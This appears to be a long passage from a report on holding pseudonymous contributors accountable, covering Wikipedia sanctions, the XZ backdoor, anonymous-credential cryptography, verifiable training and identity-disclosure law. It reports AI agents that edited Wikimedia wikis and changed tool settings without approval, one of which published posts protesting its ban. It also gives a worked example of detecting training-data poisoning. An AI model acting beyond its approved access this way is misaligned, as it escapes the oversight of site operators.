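Administrators have to answer for their decisions too. Nearly everything they do appears in a public log, and those who lose the community's trust lose their position, according to Techdirt. Larry Sanger disagrees, writing in *End indefinite blocking* that administrators largely lack accountability and that appeals are too slow to be useful. He cites a two-week period in which nearly half of all blocks were indefinite, but this doesn't show that the blocks were unfair, since many accounts exist only to vandalize or advertise.

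In June 2026 Wikipedia editors banned the site's cofounder Larry Sanger, who uses his real name. He had proposed a group to bring more "intellectual diversity" to the site and invited his 91,000 followers on X to influence the discussion about it, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'*. Wikipedia forbids recruiting people to sway a discussion. The ban took effect before the usual 72-hour minimum for debate had passed, so Sanger has a fair complaint about procedure. In the Washington Examiner's *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show*, he blames "anonymous demagogues" who rule through vague rules and alliances. But the evidence against him was a public post, which people could judge without knowing the editors' legal names.

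### Finding one person behind several accounts

Bans and warnings have little effect on a Wikipedia editor who can carry on under another name. When other editors suspect this, they file a report with public evidence, such as two accounts that make the same unusual argument in the same odd phrasing. A CheckUser, a volunteer with access to technical data about accounts, then decides whether the evidence justifies a search, because Wikipedia does not allow speculative ones. If it does, the CheckUser compares the accounts' IP addresses and the browser details they send to the site. Other editors normally see only a verdict, such as "confirmed", "likely" or "unrelated", so they can learn that two accounts belong to one person without learning who that person is.

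The Foundation keeps this data for only about 90 days, so someone who waits long enough leaves nothing to compare. The method also can't detect friends who agree to support each other, since they are different people. In April 2025 an editor reported four accounts that seemed to be working together on articles about Israel and the Palestinians. The investigation closed with no action, but the Arbitration Committee banned two of the four from the site based on private evidence of coordination, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025).

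### Temporary accounts

Since November 2025, English Wikipedia has given logged-out editors temporary accounts, which show a generated username instead of an IP address. When a visitor first edits, the software creates the account and stores a cookie in the browser. Later edits from that browser appear under the same name for up to 90 days, unless the visitor clears the cookie.

In effect, each visitor now gets a short-lived pseudonym, which can be better than a shared IP address for telling people apart. But a vandal can get a new name by clearing the cookie, so editors who deal with vandalism still need the addresses. CheckUsers can see them, as can administrators who accept the Foundation's conditions. Other editors can apply for access if their accounts are at least six months old and have at least 300 edits. The software logs these lookups, and the addresses are available for 90 days.

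People who can't see the IP addresses of logged-out editors have lost a way of spotting conflicts of interest. Researchers used this method to study partisan edits during British Columbia's 2020 election. A journalist who wants to know whether a politician's office has edited an article without logging in must now rely on a volunteer with access, who may not be allowed to reveal the address.

### The January 2025 decision on Israel and Palestine

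The Arbitration Committee's best-known recent case, *Palestine-Israel articles 5*, grew out of complaints against individual editors. Administrators handle such complaints at the Arbitration Enforcement noticeboard, where they apply the Committee's earlier rulings on contentious subjects. In *Analyzing commonalities of some contentious topics*, Barkeep49 (2025) counted 173 cases there between January 1 and December 16, 2024, of which 81 concerned Israel and Palestine and 18 concerned gender, the next largest subject.

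These 81 cases took about six days on average, no longer than the others. The noticeboard worked less well when a case required judging more than two editors at once, as happens when several people seem to be taking turns in a dispute. In 2024, administrators gave up on two such cases and referred them to the Committee.

The Committee took evidence in public. In one submission, an editor analyzed 12 long discussions on the talk page of the article "Zionism" and found debates that ran for months, the same people appearing repeatedly, and a serious problem with people using several accounts. The deadline for evidence was December 14, followed by a week for discussing possible remedies, and the target date for the decision was January 11 (Bri, *Palestine-Israel articles 5*, 2024). The Committee closed the case on January 23, 2025 (Jewish Journal, *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors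 from Israel-Palestine Area*, 2025).

Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee indefinitely banned eight editors from the topic of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, with a right to appeal after 12 months. Six were on the pro-Palestinian side and two on the pro-Israel side. Their offenses included repeatedly undoing others' changes, insulting people, misrepresenting sources and closing debates on their own authority, according to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*. *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025) reports that the Committee voted 8–6 against banning one of the two pro-Israel editors from the whole site. The Committee instead imposed a suspended ban that it could quickly activate after a new complaint.

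The Committee also gave administrators a new sanction, the "balanced editing restriction". Editors under it may make no more than a third of their edits over any 30 days on the conflict, counting only edits to articles, drafts and their talk pages. An editor who has made 120 such edits in the past 30 days, 50 of them on the conflict, is at 42% and must stay away from the subject until the share falls, for example by making 30 edits about something else. Administrators can impose the restriction without proving misconduct or establishing the editor's motives. A separate rule limits the subject to accounts with at least 500 edits and 30 days of history, so a replacement account takes time and work to build.

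The arbitrators judged the eight editors on their public record and did not need to know who they were. A legal name might have shown whether someone was paying one of the editors, but the Committee was deciding whether they had disrupted discussions, which it could judge by reading those discussions.

### The burden on volunteers

Ryan McGrady's study *The block log* (2025) covers about 20 million blocks made on English Wikipedia over two decades. The total is a poor measure of how many people misbehave, because administrators use bots to block proxies (services that hide a user's IP address) before anyone misuses them. One such bot has made more blocks than any other account in the site's history.

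Excluding proxy blocks, vandalism accounts for about a quarter of blocks today, down from a majority in the early years. Blocks for advertising and for running several accounts have increased. Administrators also give vaguer reasons, such as "disruption", and block people for longer. McGrady reads this as a sign of strain. Vague reasons also weaken accountability, since a newcomer who doesn't know what "disruption" means can hardly respond.

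For many years the most active tenth of administrators made about 80% of the blocks. In 2024 their share fell to 37%, largely because one prolific administrator changed what they were doing. The system is fragile because one volunteer can alter it so much. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026) found that the number of administrators had been stable or growing since 2018 in more than half of 284 language editions, but that about two-thirds of the very active editions were losing them.

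The arbitrators are overloaded too. In 2025 *Jewish Journal* published a 244-page dossier on the Discord group that had coordinated edits about the conflict. An anonymous source had already sent the Committee a link to it, but an arbitrator had not opened the link, fearing it was unsafe. Another arbitrator said that someone had forgotten "a couple emails out of literally thousands". The Committee has since appointed one of its members to track its correspondence. When it reviewed the dossier, it left three earlier sanctions unchanged and took no action against several people who had made only a few edits and had since stopped. It banned one person named in the dossier from the site, based on separate evidence.

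### Banned editors' text stays

A Wikipedia ban stops future edits but does not remove earlier ones. Editors may undo anything a banned person adds in violation of the ban, but they judge older contributions on their merits. The ADL complained in October 2026 that nobody had systematically reviewed what the banned editors wrote about Israel. A longtime editor who runs a blog about Wikipedia told Jewish Journal that "there is no accountability for Wikipedia content".

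Someone who insults people may also write accurate, well-sourced paragraphs, so volunteers need to review a banned editor's work rather than delete all of it. Administrators barred an editor with more than 54,000 edits from articles on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, according to JNS's *Wikipedia bans anti-Israel editor from editing articles on Israeli-Palestinian conflict*. At one minute per edit, a full review of that account would take more than 900 hours. Until volunteers find the time, AI developers will keep copying the unreviewed text along with the rest of the site.

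### The XZ backdoor

Wikipedia's penalties work on people who value their pseudonym's reputation. In 2024 programmers discovered that someone had built up a good reputation in order to abuse it. The case involved XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system, which a single unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained for years. In late 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. During 2022 several unfamiliar accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. He did, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions.

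In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many of the world's servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it while investigating why remote logins on a test machine took half a second too long. He published his findings on March 29, before the code had reached most stable versions of Linux.

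The project's public history showed only part of the attack. Jia Tan had disguised most of the malicious code as test files for the compression software and put the script that activated it only in the release package, which few people compared with the public code.

A real-name rule would probably not have stopped the xz Utils backdoor. "Jia Tan" already looks like an ordinary legal name, so a rule that took people's word would have changed nothing. Checking identity documents might have deterred a lone criminal and would have given the police somewhere to start. But nobody has publicly established who ran the account, and many security researchers suspect a government, which could have supplied the documents, because few others would spend more than two years on such a plan. The rule would also have burdened honest volunteers at a project that badly needed help.

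Having a second person approve each release and building the software directly from the public code would have had a better chance of stopping the backdoor. Wikipedia is less exposed to this kind of betrayal because anyone can reverse a bad edit in seconds, whereas nobody could have recovered data stolen through the backdoor. But someone who had patiently made 500 edits could still slant an article, and a model trained before anyone noticed would learn from it.

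### AI agents without approval

Blocking an account does even less to an AI agent, which has no reputation to protect. Wikipedia allows automated editing if the operator discloses it and the community approves. In March 2026 editors banned an agent that had written articles without approval, including one on "Constitutional AI", a method of training chatbots. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reported that the agent then published blog posts complaining about the ban. According to Gizmodo, the agent's human operator called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to editors trying to identify him. He also said that he "might have suggested" the blog posts. Editors had good reason to look for him, because only he could explain what the agent had done.

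In a larger case, the Wikimedia Foundation said on October 5, 2026, that it had found edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Almost all were tests in "sandbox" areas, and none were on pages that general readers see, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so the agents could use it to fetch data from other websites. Nobody had sought approval. The agents had also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a data service in May.

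Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, explains that the Foundation found this only because it went looking after reports that AI agents had tried to break into other websites. The Foundation published a list of the edits but said it had been difficult to work out who was responsible. It wants AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify. This is much easier to justify than demanding Marshwren's name, because it exposes a company rather than a private person. But even after OpenAI was identified, it did not respond when journalists asked about the findings, and Wikipedia's editors have no power to make it answer.

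### Which aims the process meets

Wikipedia's process is better at getting contributors to explain their reasons than at meeting the other three aims of accountability. Marshwren has to defend a disputed date in public, under the same name as every earlier answer. The main weakness is that contributors can conceal a motive, such as payment from a client.

Punishment works on people who want to keep their accounts, such as long-standing editors who would lose years of work. Vandals and spies lose very little, and punishing an editor can't compensate someone whom an article has defamed. Wikipedia has excellent tools for correcting articles but too few people to use them, and nobody has a duty to review a banned editor's old work. The page history credits Marshwren's pseudonym for the sentence about the bridge, but a developer removes that credit when cleaning the text for training, and Marshwren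 is never paid.

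## Cryptographic ways to be accountable without giving a name

When Wikipedia bans a person, it can block only accounts and IP addresses, so a banned editor may return under a new name. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have looked for ways to enforce a ban on a person, whatever name they use, without revealing who they are. Many of their designs use anonymous credentials, which let people prove something about themselves, such as membership in good standing, without giving their names.

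### A different pseudonym for every organization

In *Security without Identification* (1985), David Chaum warned that companies and governments were starting to combine their computer records, and that ID numbers would let them assemble a file on everyone. He proposed that people use a different number, or "digital pseudonym", with each organization.

The difficulty is that organizations often need to know something that only another organization can confirm. Chaum explained his solution with paper envelopes. Suppose a wiki lets only qualified teachers edit its articles on schools, and Marshwren is one:

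1. Marshwren writes two random pseudonyms on a slip of paper, one for the teachers' college and one for the wiki, each in its own assigned place.
2. Marshwren puts the slip in an envelope lined with carbon paper. A window in the envelope shows only the college's pseudonym.
3. The college recognizes the pseudonym as a graduate's and stamps a repeating pattern across the whole envelope. The carbon copies the pattern onto the slip.
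4. Marshwren moves the slip to a new envelope, whose window shows only the wiki's pseudonym and the part of the pattern next to it.

The wiki's operators now know that this pseudonym belongs to a qualified teacher, but they can't see the pseudonym that the college uses for the teacher. In the computer version, the stamp is a "blind signature", which the college makes without seeing what it is signing.

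To stop people from preparing several slips, Chaum suggested an agency that takes a thumbprint, checks that it is not already on file, and stamps one slip per person with an "is-a-person" credential. The agency would hold thumbprints but could not connect them to pseudonyms. Chaum argued that the organizations could not link one person's pseudonyms even if they shared all their records and had unlimited computing power.

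His system could still penalize people. Before selling on credit, a shop reserves a blank space on the customer's slip, which it stamps when the customer pays. Other organizations can ask to see a narrow strip of all the reserved spaces. If a stamp is missing, they can turn the customer away without learning which shop is owed. This works for debts because a missed deadline is a matter of fact, but people can disagree about whether an edit is slanted.

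### Group signatures

Six years later, Chaum and van Heyst (1991) introduced a scheme in *Group Signatures* that lets someone reveal a contributor's identity. Each member of a group signs messages with their own secret key. Anyone can check a signature against the group's single public key, which shows that some member signed but not which one. The group's manager, often called the opener in this role, has another secret key that can extract the signer's identity from any signature, according to *Foundations of Group Signatures*.

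An association of nurses could use group signatures to supply medical answers for training data. A developer would know that a nurse wrote each answer, and the association could find out which nurse wrote a dangerous one. It could then expel her, or give her name to a regulator or a court. Group signatures are therefore the only scheme here that could help someone like John Seigenthaler, who needed to know whom to sue.

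But the opener's key works on every signature, whether or not the signer has misbehaved. The association may promise to use the key only in serious cases, but the cryptography does not enforce that promise.

Some designs avoid this by defining misconduct precisely. In certain electronic cash systems, people stay anonymous unless they spend the same digital coin twice, which gives the bank enough information to identify them. Nobody has found a similarly precise definition of a bad Wikipedia edit.

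### Blocking Tor users without identifying them

Wikipedia blocks Tor because an administrator can't tell a vandal who uses it from anyone else who does. In 2007 Johnson, Kapadia and colleagues, in *Nymble*, proposed a system that would let Wikipedia block only the vandal. It relies on two organizations that must not share their records:

1. A contributor connects without Tor to the Pseudonym Manager, which sees the person's IP address and returns a pseudonym computed from it. It does not learn which site the person wants to use.
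2. The contributor connects through Tor to the Nymble Manager, shows the pseudonym, and asks for access to Wikipedia. The Nymble Manager returns 288 tickets, one for each five minutes of the day.
3. The contributor gives Wikipedia the current ticket when editing. Wikipedia can't tell that two tickets belong to the same person.
4. If Wikipedia objects to an edit, it sends the ticket to the Nymble Manager and receives a token that identifies the same person's later tickets.
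5. At the end of the day the block expires.

The tickets come from a chain of secret values. A hash function turns each value into the next, and another turns each value into a ticket. If Wikipedia complains at 5 p.m. about an edit made at 2 p.m., it receives the secret value for 5:05, from which it can compute every later ticket that day. It can't work backwards through the hashes to the earlier tickets, so it can't connect the contributor's earlier edits to each other.

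Wikipedia could complain for any reason, without proof. The two managers could identify a contributor's IP address only by combining their records. The system's main weakness is that someone with several IP addresses gets several sets of tickets.

#### Removing the need for trust

Later that year, *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials* (Tsang, Au and colleagues, 2007) described a system in which nobody can identify a contributor, even by combining records. The system uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

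A group manager checks that a person is eligible and signs a credential containing a secret number, *x*, that only the person knows. On each visit the person's computer picks a random number, *s*, and sends the site *s* and a ticket, *t*:

t = H(s, site)ˣ

Here *H* is a hash function that turns *s* and the site's name into an element of a mathematical group. Multiplication in this group is easy, but working out *x* from *t* is thought to be infeasible. The ticket changes with every visit because *s* does.

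The site blocks someone by adding the *s* and *t* from their visit to its blacklist. For each entry, every visitor's computer then raises H(s, site) to the power of its own *x*, checks that the result differs from *t*, and sends a zero-knowledge proof that no entry matches. A blocked person cannot produce the proof, and the site learns only that someone on its list tried to get in. The site can lift the block by removing the entry.

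Logging in to the system gets slower as the blacklist grows. On a 2007 desktop computer, it took 0.06 seconds with an empty list, 1.19 seconds with 400 entries and 4.53 seconds with 1,600. At that rate, a login with a million entries, far fewer than the blocks in English Wikipedia's log, would take about 47 minutes and transfer 270 megabytes. *BLAC*, a follow-up by Tsang, Au and colleagues (2008), describes a system that blocks people only after a chosen number of offenses.

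Nymble and the blacklist system are both designed to prevent a site from linking a person's past visits. This is a drawback for training data, because editors who found one false date could not look up the same person's other edits. Cleaning a dataset requires each contributor to keep the same pseudonym over time.

### Personhood credentials

A more recent proposal provides one. In August 2024 Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, a group from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and elsewhere, argued that AI would soon make it easy to run thousands of convincing fake accounts. They proposed credentials that show only that the holder is a real person. Such a system has to meet two requirements:

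- An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential, and makes people renew or reconfirm it to limit theft and sale.
- The holder has a separate pseudonym for each site. Sites and issuers cannot connect these pseudonyms to each other or to the person, even if they share their records.

A person's pseudonym stays the same on any one site, so if the site suspends it, they can't come back by opening a new account. This would do much of what a CheckUser does without anyone seeing an IP address. A site could also allow each person, say, three accounts that nobody can link.

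Adler and colleagues favor having several issuers because a single one would have too much power. But someone with credentials from five issuers can appear as five people on a site that accepts all five credentials.

| Scheme | Who can identify the contributor | What triggers a consequence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaum's credentials | Nobody | Failing to meet an obligation that the person accepted, such as a debt | Other organizations turn the person away |
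| Group signatures | The group manager | Whatever the manager decides | The manager reveals the person's identity |
| Nymble | The two managers together, through the IP address | Any complaint by the site | A block for the rest of the day |
| Blacklistable credentials | Nobody | Any decision by the site | A block until the site lifts it |
| Personhood credentials | Nobody, if the system works as designed | Breaking the site's rules | Suspension, with no way to return under a new account |

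### A worked example

Suppose that a question-and-answer site adopts personhood credentials and that an AI company trains its models on the site's posts. Someone joins the site in order to poison the data:

1. **Enrollment.** The person shows a passport to an issuer, which checks that it has not already given this person a credential. The person's phone generates a secret number, *x*, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
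2. **Joining.** The phone computes a pseudonym, P = H(site)ˣ, and proves that it comes from a valid credential. This is the formula for blacklist tickets without the random number, so the result is always the same on this site and different on every other.
3. **Posting.** The site stores P with every post, and the AI company keeps P in each record of its training data.
4. **Discovery.** The company finds 250 records in which the same odd phrase comes just before a stretch of gibberish. All of them contain P.
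5. **Removal.** A search for P finds another 900 posts that look harmless. The company can't be sure that they are, so it removes all 1,150.
6. **Barring.** The site puts P on its list of barred pseudonyms. The person tries again with a new email address and IP address, but the phone can only produce P.

The issuer knows the person's name but not that they joined the site. The site and the company know everything posted under P but not who posted it. P is also safer than the author IDs in OriginBlame, because it is a large random number that nobody can guess.

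The scheme is better at cleaning up poison than at preventing it. In 50 days, one person posting five times a day could write the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. Limiting people to one account each would do more to stop campaigns that need a crowd, such as fake accounts outvoting real users.

The separate pseudonyms also make cleanup harder. If the attacker had planted text on three sites, the company could not use P to find the text on the other two and would have to search for the odd phrase. The company must also trust the site not to attach P to posts that P's holder never wrote. The phone could prevent this by signing each post.

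On Wikipedia, removing everything connected with P would raise the same problem as in Xue's experiments, because several people write each article.

### Proving what a model learned from

After the cleanup, the company says its next model will not learn from the 1,150 records. Outsiders normally have to trust this claim, but a zero-knowledge proof of training could let them check it without seeing the data or the model.

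The company first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the dataset. The code reveals nothing about the data, but if the company later changes the data, the code will no longer match. The company then proves that running a stated training procedure on the committed data produces its model. *ZKBoost* (2026) does this for a much simpler kind of model and guarantees that anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset that yields the model.

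The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that lets an auditor request the result of any calculation on the committed dataset, with a proof that the company did it correctly. An auditor could use it to count the records that contain P, and the count should be zero.

Proving a full training run is still far too slow for large language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Even for a small network that reads handwritten digits, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that it took 16.7 seconds to prove a computation that ran in 1.5 seconds.

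Researchers have tried several ways to avoid proving every step of a model's training. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves, without retracing each step, that a language model was trained on an authorized dataset. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, prove only fine-tuning, a shorter round of training in which their method adjusts a small set of added parameters. They report 17 to 31 seconds per step, or roughly two to four days for 10,000 steps run in sequence. But their proof starts from an existing public model and doesn't cover that model's earlier training, when developers use most of the text from Wikipedia and forums.

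Liang and colleagues have a method for proving how well a finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses. Proving the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters takes about two minutes. An auditor could choose one of P's poisoned posts. If the model predicted the post suspiciously well, it had probably learned from it, though a poor prediction would not prove that it hadn't. The method doesn't show which data the company used.

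Even a perfect proof of training would only connect a model to a list of records. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes attacks in which the company forges the dataset it commits to. The company could remove P from a record and keep the text, and the audit would still find zero records containing P.

### What people already use

The designs closest to Wikipedia's problem remain prototypes. Johnson and colleagues wrote a Firefox extension and tested Nymble on a single machine. According to the *Nymble Support Pages*, the team later revised the protocol thoroughly. Tsang and colleagues built a small web forum but left out the registration step.

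Related systems have many more users. Apple and Cloudflare use Privacy Pass, which lets a browser present anonymous tokens instead of solving a puzzle, but a token is evidence of a device or a solved puzzle, not of a person. World, a private company, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and says it has verified about 18 million people (Porcelli, *Clear Human Web*, 2026). Its app is available in more than 150 countries, but people must still visit an Orb to prove they are human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). World is also offering its credentials to banks and as a way to check who is behind an AI agent (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026).

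European Union countries must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. Porcelli proposes using the wallet to obtain Privacy Pass tokens, which would show that the holder is a person. The tokens carry no pseudonym, so they could keep bots off a site but could not help a developer find one contributor's records. The wallets can create a separate pseudonym for each site, but under the current design a user can delete one and get another. The barred poisoner in the worked example could therefore return within minutes.

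Nobody appears to have tested any of these credentials on training data. Akgül and colleagues tested their proofs on real fine-tuning data, but without pseudonymous contributors.

### How the schemes fail

#### Compelled or hacked issuers

Governments can order an organization to hand over its secrets, and hackers can steal them. A group manager is the most attractive target, because its one key can be used to identify everyone who has ever signed. With Nymble, a government or hacker would need secrets from both of its managers. Under Porcelli's design, a government could learn which of its residents hold tokens and how often they get more, but not which sites they visit. In a country where few people want such tokens, being on that list might be enough to get someone questioned.

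An issuer of personhood credentials has no record that links a name to the pseudonym P. But police who seize a contributor's phone and extract the secret *x* can compute P for any site and show that the phone's owner wrote every post under that pseudonym, which makes the posts harder to deny than posts under an ordinary username.

A dishonest issuer, or a hacker with its signing key, could also create thousands of valid credentials for people who don't exist, each with its own pseudonym. Sites could stop accepting that issuer's credentials, but this would also shut out its honest users.

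#### People without documents

Adler and colleagues say that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and that refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. They also warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and that readers might dismiss people who don't have one. A site could make credentials optional, but then a poisoner could contribute without one.

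Even people who qualify for a credential may not bother to get one. The wikis Hill and Shaw studied lost good edits by requiring accounts, and getting a credential is more work than creating an account.

#### Sold and borrowed credentials

The cryptography proves that someone holds a credential, but not that the holder is personally using the account. Adler and colleagues expect that if sites don't limit how many accounts each person can verify, "authentication farms" will appear, where people verify accounts and hand them to AI systems. Porcelli cites Idena, a system whose members rented out their keys even though it used live tests to verify that they were human.

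A limit of one account per credential makes renting credentials expensive for anyone who needs thousands of accounts. The limit matters less to a poisoner, who may need only one account, and barring that account punishes the lender. People who lose a credential need a replacement, but a barred person could falsely claim a loss to get a new *x*. Tsang and colleagues suggest making replacements traceable for a period.

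Some lending of credentials is legitimate. Porcelli's design deliberately lets people send AI agents to read or fetch pages for them, and a site can't tell the agent from its owner. A developer therefore can't determine from a personhood credential whether a human wrote the text or whether a drug company is paying that human.

#### The writing itself

None of these schemes changes what a contributor writes. A dataset that stores P with each record groups one person's posts together, and a language model can use details in those posts to link P to a name.

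Chaum advised people to change their pseudonyms periodically so that organizations could not collect too much information about them. If the question-and-answer site issued new pseudonyms every year, each would reveal less about its holder, but a developer who found a poisoned post could remove only that contributor's records from the same year. To keep barred people out, the site would also need contributors to prove, as in Tsang and colleagues' system, that none of the barred pseudonyms had been theirs.

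## When a contributor's identity may be demanded

Very few contributors use anonymous credentials, so Marshwren's name stays secret only as long as no one is required to disclose it or the traces leading to it. Courts, prosecutors, legislators and regulators can all demand such information, and the rules differ by country.

### The United States

In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled for Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers an author's decision to stay anonymous. Ohio argued that it required names to prevent fraud, but the Court replied that the state could punish fraud directly.

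Anonymous writers can still lose their anonymity in a lawsuit. Someone who says that an unknown person defamed them can sue "John Doe" and ask a judge to make the website identify the writer. Companies could file weak suits just to learn who their critics are, so judges have devised tests to apply first. The best known comes from a New Jersey appeals court, which in 2001 considered a request by Dendrite International, a software company, to identify people who had criticized it on a Yahoo message board. Under the *Dendrite* test, whoever wants the name must:

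1. try to notify the writer, for example on the same message board, and allow time to object
2. quote the exact statements at issue
3. show that the statements would be unlawful if the allegations were true
4. produce evidence for each part of the claim
5. persuade the judge that the strength of the case and the need for the name outweigh the writer's right to anonymity

Dendrite lost because it had not shown that the messages harmed it. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court used a shorter test, which requires notice to the writer and enough evidence to take the claim to a jury. The person suing need not prove things that depend on knowing who the writer is, such as the writer's state of mind. The court refused to let a town councilman identify someone who had insulted him on a blog, because readers would have taken the comments as opinion. Courts in other states use variations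 of these tests, some weaker, and the US Supreme Court has never chosen among them.

John Seigenthaler would probably have passed either test, because he could show that the Wikipedia article about him stated a falsehood as fact. A politician who dislikes the emphasis of a well-sourced article would fail.

Prosecutors face a lower bar. They can subpoena evidence for a grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, to identify some of its users. The court asked only whether the grand jury was investigating in good faith.

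*Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (Trujillo, 2026) describes a newer case, in which a Reddit user had replied to a post about a Minnesota immigration officer. The Department of Homeland Security first sought the user's identity with an administrative subpoena, which an agency issues itself. The department withdrew it after the user challenged it in court, and the government then obtained a grand jury subpoena for much of the same information. The user's challenge to the second subpoena is now before a federal appeals court in Washington. Trujillo works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that has filed a brief supporting the user. The court has sealed the case, so outsiders can't fully assess the government's reasons. But if prosecutors can use a grand jury to get information that an agency stopped seeking after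 a court challenge, the *Dendrite* test offers little protection against the government.

Congress can also issue subpoenas. Courts rarely block them in advance, because the Constitution shields lawmakers' official acts from lawsuits. A recipient who objects usually has to refuse and risk prosecution for contempt. But in 1957 the Supreme Court said there is "no congressional power to expose for the sake of exposure". In 1963 it ruled that a Florida legislative committee could not make the local head of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, check suspected communists' names against the organization's membership list. The committee had not shown a substantial connection between the organization and the subversion it was investigating.

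In 2025 the House Oversight Committee asked the Wikimedia Foundation, by letter and not by subpoena, for identifying details of disciplined editors. The letter's signers cited a House rule that lets the committee investigate "any matter" at "any time". Congress makes laws about foreign influence and may gather facts for them, so Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus 'Bias' Complaints* (2025) goes too far in arguing that Congress has "absolutely zero constitutional authority" to investigate a website's editorial decisions. The request for editors' identities is harder to defend, because it is not limited to cases of foreign influence. Six weeks after the letter's deadline, an aide to Representative Nancy Mace told JNS that the Foundation was engaging with the committee but had not yet produced the documents.

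### India

Asian News International (ANI), a large Indian news agency, sued the Wikimedia Foundation in July 2024 over the Wikipedia article about the agency, which reported accusations that it was a propaganda tool for the government. ANI asked for 20 million rupees, then about $240,000. On August 20, the Delhi High Court ordered the Foundation to disclose who had written the disputed passages, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Delhi High Court ordered Wikimedia Foundation to disclose identities of editors*. The order came at the start of the case, before any court had decided whether the passages were defamatory. Under either American test, ANI would have had to produce evidence before getting the names.

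When the Foundation did not comply, the judge began contempt proceedings. The Foundation appealed, a step that Bar and Bench's *ANI versus Wikipedia* calls rare for an online platform in India. The appeal judges were unsympathetic, but the two sides reached a compromise in November 2024. The Foundation itself would deliver the court papers to the three editors, so ANI could proceed against them without learning their names, according to Newslaundry (2025).

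By March 28, 2026, one editor had hired lawyers and asked the Delhi High Court to reject ANI's suit, according to an order in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Wikimedia Foundation Inc & Ors* (2026). The order identifies the editor only as "D-3", for the third defendant. The Foundation had made a similar request, and ANI had asked for permission to put written questions to the Foundation. Twenty months after ANI sued, the court had not decided any of these applications.

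In May 2025, India's Supreme Court overturned an order to remove Wikipedia's article about the lawsuit, calling the order disproportionate, as JURIST's *India Supreme Court reverses takedown order against Wikimedia on free speech grounds* (2025) reports. The ruling protects what editors write about the case but does not settle when a court may ask who they are.

### The United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, the main threat to pseudonymous editors has come from a general law, the Online Safety Act 2023. It puts the heaviest duties on "Category 1" services, which must let adults verify their identity and filter out people who have not. Under 2025 regulations, a site is in Category 1 if it recommends content to users and has more than 34 million monthly users in the UK. The threshold falls to 7 million if users can also forward or share posts.

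In the High Court of Justice case *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), the Foundation challenged the regulations together with an editor whom the judge called BLN. BLN has made almost 140,000 edits, serves as an administrator and a CheckUser, and has received threats on websites that target administrators. If the duties applied to Wikipedia, BLN would have to hand over proof of identity, which hackers might steal, or give up some of this work. The government did not dispute this evidence.

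Filtering also works badly for articles with many authors. The article on Queen Elizabeth II has had more than 18,000 edits, and 11 people wrote its first sentence. A reader who filtered out unverified editors might see only fragments. Mr Justice Johnson suggested showing such readers only pages whose current authors had all verified their identity, but acknowledged that this would leave them a small part of the encyclopedia.

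The Act would also require Wikipedia to let verified users block unverified ones from interacting with their posts. EFF, which supported the Foundation alongside the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, warned that this would expose Wikipedia to manipulation. A verified vandal could insert a falsehood and block unverified editors such as Marshwren from removing it.

The judge dismissed the challenge in August 2025, finding no legal flaw in the government's decision to make the regulations. He refused permission for the human rights arguments because the Foundation and BLN had not argued that the regulations covered Wikipedia, and so could not show that they were victims. He added that the government did not have a "green light" to impose rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia. *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act* (Bradley-Schmieg, 2026) reports that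 the regulator, Ofcom, told the Foundation on July 10, 2026 that Wikipedia was not in Category 1.

The decision may not last. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* lists Wikipedia as an "emerging" Category 1 service, meaning it has at least 75% of the users needed for that category. The listing brings no extra duties. Ofcom cites only the 34 million threshold in Wikipedia's entry, so it apparently accepted that Wikipedia has no sharing function of the relevant kind. If so, Wikipedia would enter Category 1 if its monthly UK users grew by about a third from the roughly 26 million it had at the time of the court case. Bradley-Schmieg, one of the Foundation's lawyers, wants a permanent exemption.

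Ofcom put Reddit and Quora, whose users supply a large amount of AI training text, in Category 1. From 2027 the sites will have to offer their users identity checks. Users who decline can keep posting under a pseudonym but will lose readers who choose to filter out unverified users. Ofcom is still consulting on the details.

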